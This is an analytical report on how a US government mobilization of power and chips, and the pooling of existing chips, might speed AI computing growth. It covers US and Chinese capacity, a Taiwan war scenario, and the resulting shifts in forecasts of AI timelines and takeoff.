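Chipmakers delivered enough chips in 2026 to use about 25 GW. The estimates below are based on deliveries growing by 40% a year, down from 90% in the past year. Growth should slow because a new chip factory takes three to five years to build and memory chips are in short supply. Spending also limits growth, since companies already invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that much faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. If American sites get three-quarters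 of the world's new chips, they could use another 25 GW in one year, 65 GW in two, 115 GW in three and 290 GW in five.

In the central case, power is scarcer than chips at every date. In the high case, chips are scarcer for at least three years, and the two limits are almost equal after five years. Buildings might be the tightest limit in the first year, because a new gigawatt site takes at least 13 months to build and only halls already under construction could use the power. The Information reports that many planned multi-gigawatt sites will not reach full power for years.

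Converting gigawatts into H100-equivalents requires knowing how many a gigawatt can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. Chips sold worldwide in 2026 averaged about 1 million per gigawatt. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a gigawatt installed in 2027 would run 1.4 million, and one installed in 2031 about 5.4 million.

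| US additions after December 2026 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power with chips to use it (GW), central / high | 18 / 25 | 50 / 65 | 80 / 115 | 135 / 280 |
| Companies alone (GW) | 10 | 25 | 45 | 105 |
| Computing (million H100-equivalents), central / high | 25 / 35 | 90 / 115 | 170 / 250 | 420 / 1,000 |
| Companies alone (million) | 15 | 45 | 95 | 380 |
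| If computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year (million) | 35 | 125 | 365 | 2,600 |

The rows for companies alone assume that American AI sites can now draw about 30 GW and will reach 100 GW at the end of 2030, as Ostrovsky projected. The starting point for the computing trend comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Growth of 2.6-fold brings that to about 40 million, and the American sites' 30 GW, out of 55 GW worldwide, would run about 22 million of them.

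Even the high case keeps up with the trend for only about two years. The trend was faster until recently, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If AI's worldwide power use kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would exceed 1,300 GW by the end of 2031, over twice what the United States generates on average. No emergency program could supply that, so the growth of AI computing will slow whether or not a state mobilizes, though mobilization would delay the slowdown.

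In the central case, mobilization puts American computing ahead of what companies would achieve alone by 11 months after two years, 9 months after three, and a month or two by the fifth year. The lead shrinks because the calculation pairs a cautious estimate for the state with an optimistic forecast for companies. If companies reach only the 50 GW that EPRI projected for 2030, the state's contribution would be much larger. In the high case, the lead is 14 to 17 months throughout.

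### A war over Taiwan

Chip supply changes the answer more than any other assumption. If chip shipments stayed at their 2026 level, American sites would get enough chips for only about 95 GW in five years, which would eliminate most of the high case. By comparison, the central power estimate would rise by about 45 GW if all 98 GW of Duke's spare capacity were delivered, and by about 30 GW if AI got half the world's turbines.

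A war or blockade over Taiwan would cut chip supply far more. It is also one of the more likely reasons for an American government to mobilize. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA's. It has factories in Arizona, but most of its production and most of the joining of processors to memory still take place in Taiwan. South Korean factories might also have trouble shipping memory chips during a war nearby.

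If shipments fell by 80% to 90%, the world would get 2.5 to 5 million H100-equivalents of new chips each year, which would use 2.5 to 5 GW at today's efficiency. Even if American sites received all of them, US AI computing would grow by 11% to 23% a year instead of more than doubling. New power plants would be nearly useless for AI until other chip factories opened.

The state would get more from the chips already in the country. American sites hold about 22 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as the central case adds in its first year. The government could take over the chips that serve chatbots and advertising and use them for a national project. Those chips already have power and cooling. Spare power would help a little by letting operators keep running old, inefficient chips that they would otherwise have replaced.

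War would also hurt the power program. The Navy would compete for turbines, generators and electricians, as it did in the 1940s. China could stop exporting batteries, transformers and the rare earths that turbine makers need. A government that expected such a war would do better to buy chips in advance than to start with power plants. The high case is plausible only if the emergency leaves trade with Taiwan and South Korea intact.

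### China

China wasted an average of 83 GW of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, and it could generate another 126 GW by running its coal plants harder. A mobilized Chinese government could probably direct 100 GW to data centers within two years. Much of the work would be building power lines and the data centers.

The supply of chips would limit China to using a small part of that power. China now has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing as NVIDIA in 2028. A central estimate based on that forecast is that China could add roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in two years and 10 million in five, including some imports. The high estimate starts from the Council on Foreign Relations' "very aggressive" case, in which Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, which would equal 3 million H100s if they performed like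 the 910C. If China added 3 million H100-equivalents in the first year and somewhat more each year after that, it would add about 7 million in two years and 30 million in five.

At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 GW and 30 million about 90 GW. China could supply either amount from its existing surplus. A war over Taiwan would narrow the gap with the United States, because China already gets few chips from TSMC and would lose less of its supply. If the United States lifted its export controls, China could power perhaps 140 million H100-equivalents of the newest chips with 100 GW, but it would have to buy them from the same factories that supply American companies.

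## What mobilization does to forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

The extra power a mobilized United States could supply would bring computing milestones forward by up to a year, or by about a year and a half at the upper bound. Pooling the chips that companies already own could bring them forward by a similar amount and would take effect sooner. Both would help less with milestones that depend on better algorithms, which have driven most of the recent progress in AI.

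"Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human abilities. A power plant that takes two years to build could affect whether AI reaches a milestone by 2030, but if construction began at the start of a six-month takeoff, the plant would not be finished before takeoff ended.

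### From more computing to an earlier date

Suppose AI computing grows by a factor g each year, and AI reaches some milestone once computing reaches a level X. Starting from C, computing after t years is C × gᵗ, so the milestone arrives after ln(X/C) / ln(g) years. If mobilization multiplies computing by m, the wait falls to ln(X/(mC)) / ln(g). The difference is

years gained = ln(m) / ln(g)

Worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a mobilization that tripled capacity would put it about 1.15 years ahead of trend, and one that multiplied it by ten would put it 2.4 years ahead.

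| Growth without mobilization | Computing doubled | Computing tripled | Computing multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | 18 months | 28 months | 59 months |
| 2.6-fold a year | 9 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 4-fold a year | 6 months | 10 months | 20 months |

The same extra power saves less time for a company that is already expanding quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. The amount of computing Anthropic and OpenAI get probably grows faster than their spending, because a dollar buys more computing each year.

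Algorithms improve at the same time, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Forecasters combine the two trends in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute grows 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows about ninefold a year. Tripling training compute then brings progress forward by six months, compared with 14 months if only compute were growing.

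However, more computing also lets researchers test more ideas. In the model that Whitfill and his coauthors use, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the computing available for experiments. Tripling the computing for both training and experiments therefore gains the full 14 months once research catches up, which in their model mostly happens within months.

### The gain from an American mobilization

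The formula needs a multiplier, which is the computing that American sites would have under mobilization divided by what companies would have built alone. The estimates for a mobilized United States give these values:

| Years after the start | Multiplier, central / high | Months gained if companies alone grew 2.6-fold a year | Months gained at companies' projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 6 / 9 | 11 / 15 |
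| 3 | 1.6 / 2.3 | 6 / 11 | 9 / 16 |
| 5 | 1.1 / 2.5 | 1 / 12 | 2 / 17 |

The gain is larger at the projected growth rate because companies without mobilization would take longer to catch up, growing only 1.7 to 1.9 times a year by then. Mobilization therefore saves the most time when private growth is slowing.

Pooling existing chips could affect AI timelines sooner than building new power plants, because the chips already have buildings, power and cooling. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. All American sites together had roughly 8 million, assuming their share of the world total was the same as it is now. A project that pooled them all would have had almost five times OpenAI's computing power. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give a similar multiplier of four to five and estimate that pooling alone would move the leading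 project forward by about a year.

A state could reassign many of the country's chips to the leading AI project within months. The project could run experiments at separate sites, but a single training run is harder to spread out because the sites need very fast links between them. Pooling chips gives that project a one-time increase in computing without adding to the country's total, and it takes away the customers whose payments would have bought the next chips. It might also lead rival teams to try fewer different ideas.

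Pooling and new power could together multiply the leading project's computing by about ten within two years. That would gain 29 months if the leading company's computing would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, or 20 months if it would have grown fourfold a year.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private computing power and spent on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. At their peaks, the programs cost 0.4% and 0.8% of national output a year, and the same shares of today's output would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

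The available computing was estimated in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing every year, would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Extending the trend in NVIDIA's sales to American companies gave a national stock of 27 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. The second result is close to the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of that size would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and would come about two years ahead of the trend.

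Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 GW for the 27 million H100-equivalents is too low. At 1.275 kW per chip, plus 10% for cooling and losses, 27 million actual H100s would need 38 GW. Berg and Ho assume newer, more efficient chips, which brings the total down to about 18.5 GW. They then seem to have multiplied by the 40% utilization to get 7.4 GW. But a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its rated power, so a site has to be able to supply nearly the full 18.5 GW.

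The correction undermines Berg and Ho's argument about supply. They reasoned that 8.8 GW of gas plants already planned for 2027 could power the whole project at one location. The corrected demand is more than twice that, and it also exceeds the capacity that Egypt connected at three sites in 38 months. They also assumed that the Defense Production Act would let the government requisition power from nearby plants, but the act no longer allows that.

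Their broader conclusion, that chips would limit the project more than power would, still holds if the project uses many sites. The 27 million chips include some that companies were going to install and power anyway, and American AI sites can already draw about 30 GW. A single 18.5 GW site by the end of 2027 is not plausible, since the largest site now needs about 1.2 GW.

No government has started such a project since, but companies have bought the chips. American sites have about 22 million H100-equivalents and should pass 27 million in early 2027, well ahead of Berg and Ho's date. At the current sites' average efficiency, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 37 GW, which suggests that even 18.5 GW was optimistic. If all the chips now at American sites were used for one 100-day training run, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

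Nobody is close to attempting a pooled run of that size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The pooled run would be about 1,500 times as large as a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Companies use most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

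### Mobilization in forecasting models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made mobilization part of his forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He projected that the largest training cluster would have about 1 million H100-equivalents and need 1 GW around 2026, growing to 10 million and 10 GW around 2028, and 100 million and 100 GW around 2030. He expected the US government to take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that American natural gas could power even the 100 GW cluster.

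His projection for 2026 was accurate. New Carlisle needs about 1.2 GW, and Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But the power of the largest site has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate it would reach only about 6 GW by late 2028. The formula puts that about half a year behind his schedule. Computing capacity may still stay on schedule, because he assumed a constant million H100-equivalents per gigawatt and newer chips provide more. Berg and Ho reviewed his numbers in 2025 and found that a data center of the size expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated.

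In other models, AI's own success prompts mobilization. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes a "wake-up", in which investors and governments recognize AI's value once it can automate a modest share of economic tasks, and spending on computing then grows much faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up and the remaining gap closes sooner. Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it.

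An emergency program would bring the wake-up forward or make it larger, so adding a mobilization on top of the jump in investment would partly count the same money twice. The model also has less detail on delivery times. Spending can jump within a quarter, but the power plants and chips it pays for take one to several years to arrive, so in a three-year takeoff much of the extra hardware would come near the end.

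Mobilization could also postpone a slowdown. Whitfill and his coauthors studied the "time horizon" of AI, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while computing for research and development also grew exponentially. In their model, the two growth rates are proportional:

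growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of computing halves, so does that of the time horizon. They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

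Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress comes after growth slows.

If mobilization kept computing growing on trend for two more years before the growth rate halved, American sites would then have 2.6 times as much computing as they would have had without mobilization. Growing that much takes one year at the trend rate of 2.6-fold a year, but two years at the slower rate of 1.6-fold. Any milestone reached after the slowdown would therefore arrive two years earlier. At the upper bound, mobilization could keep American computing on trend for about two more years.

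Whether more power would help depends on what causes the slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that companies will be unable to fund the current pace after about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, but a state could supply the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* focuses on the length of training runs. Training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year partly because runs have become longer, and growth may drop to 3.2-fold a year around March 2029, when making runs even longer stops being useful. After that, only more or better chips or better utilization would raise training compute, which makes extra power more valuable.

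The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects advanced AI too soon for most new power plants to matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would rather fire its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

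Their biggest reason comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

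The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. The estimate also fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%.

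Forecasts of AI timelines can shift by more than a mobilization would shift the events they predict. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. That shift of about a year and a half is as large as the upper-bound estimate of the time mobilization would save. The group still expects compute to matter over longer periods. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) predicted in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that slower growth in training compute would slow progress, not counting any speedup from AI's own research.

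### Software research during takeoff

If AI can speed up its own software research, takeoff could happen on roughly the hardware that exists when it begins. Whether it would depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common measure:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

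In the simplest version, if r is above 1, each improvement makes AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. In Davidson's illustration, which holds computing hardware fixed, progress then accelerates sharply within five to eight months of full automation. If r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the productivity gains and the process gradually dies out.

Some algorithms work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Past growth in computing therefore made new algorithms look more valuable than they would be on fixed hardware, so estimates of r may be too high. Davidson thinks the error is small, because he believes companies measure progress every few months, before computing has grown much. If he is wrong, a software takeoff is less likely and extra hardware would help more.

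METR's finding gives some idea of how much computing still matters to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that if overall progress has doubled while computing has grown at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She assumed that researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, with research speed proportional to the square root of each, which implies that AI would have had to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Since ideas get harder to find, she guessed that the figure is now about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally report 12.

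If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of progress, the supply of computing limits research considerably. Under Cotra's assumption, doubling the computing for experiments would speed up the search for better algorithms by 41%. A project that pooled five times as much computing would search 2.2 times as fast.

New power would do little to shorten an eight-month takeoff. After a year of mobilization, American sites would have about 1.3 times as much computing as they would have had without it, or 1.5 times at the upper bound. By the square-root rule, that would speed up research by 13% to 24%. Even if all the extra computing were available from the first day, it would shorten the takeoff by only one to one and a half months. Pooling chips could cut the takeoff roughly in half. New power plants would matter in such a takeoff only if the state started building them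 years beforehand.

Whitfill and his coauthors assume the opposite extreme, in which computing for experiments alone limits algorithmic progress. Additional AI researchers would mostly wait for results, and a software-only takeoff could not happen. Takeoff would last years, and whoever added chips and power fastest would progress fastest. METR's finding that AI assistance has sped up progress counts against this extreme. Cotra's tenfold figure suggests a middle case in which more computing helps but progress does not stop without it.

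### A fully automated economy

Even a takeoff driven by software would eventually need more electricity, because running AI and building robots both take power. The 2026 study *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work using today's production methods. For each of 398 American industries, the study tabulates the inputs used to make a dollar of output, how much equipment is needed and how quickly that equipment wears out. These figures give the fastest rate at which the economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested all its output.

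| Added in turn | Doubling time at today's operating hours (years) | Doubling time running around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time for construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Labor costs make little difference, because a robot that costs $30,000 would pay for itself in about six weeks. Running factories around the clock helps more, as running power plants harder did in the Second World War. With round-the-clock operation and no construction delays, the economy would double in 0.9 years on fossil fuels but in about 1.5 years on solar power and batteries, which need more equipment for the same output.

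These rates apply only after the US economy has shifted from consumer goods and services toward machinery, which would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%. The estimated time for this transition is several years. Power supply would be one of the slower parts, since power plants need a lot of capital and take a long time to build. A mobilization that had already expanded turbine factories and transmission lines would shorten the wait. The calculation also assumes that robots can do every physical job, which they cannot do yet.

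The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much power AI workers would need. The study assumes that a 12 kW server can replace about 130 human workers, based on the median of one estimate of the brain's computing power. Replacing the thinking of all 160 million American workers would then take about 15 GW, less than a mobilized state could add in its first year. But the estimate of the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude, so the power needed could be from 0.15 GW to 1,500 GW, and the upper figure is three times what the country now generates on average.

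Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, divide the same process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then replace the workers and double in number about once a year, in line with the input-output study. Finally, tiny machines copy themselves within days or weeks. The last stage is very speculative, but the first resembles what a mobilization could do, because AI could plan the sites and train the welders and electricians that a crash program lacks.

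### Algorithms, testing and pauses

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent improvement in models' capabilities. If that continues, extra computing gains less time than the basic formula suggests. Davidson mentions rumors that companies' algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and computing grows 2.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow 26-fold a year. Tripling the training compute would then gain four months, and multiplying it by ten would gain less than nine months.

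Computing can still be important when training runs are small. A million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half, but companies found the better algorithms by running experiments on many more chips. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The gain from mobilization therefore depends on how much of the new computing goes to experiments and how much those experiments improve the algorithms.

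Testing also takes time, which extra money cannot easily shorten. Before a large training run, engineers try out its methods at smaller scales, and Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. If a national project enlarged its runs tenfold at a time and needed four months for each step, going from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 13 months even if every chip were ready on the first day. The project could use the extra chips for experiments in the meantime.

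An emergency might also lead a government to slow AI down. Lifland and his coauthors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they expect companies to build superhuman AI researchers before they know how to align them. In the proposal Kaplan was responding to, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to adopt common limits and not to pass each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. A war over Taiwan would reduce the supply of chips whatever the government wanted. In the grid shortages of 2026, the government put other customers ahead of data centers.

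The formula also applies to slowdowns. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. That multiplies research computing by 0.3, which at 2.6-fold annual growth delays milestones by about 15 months. Such a cut would cancel the gain from an upper-bound mobilization, and a government could impose it without waiting for new power plants.
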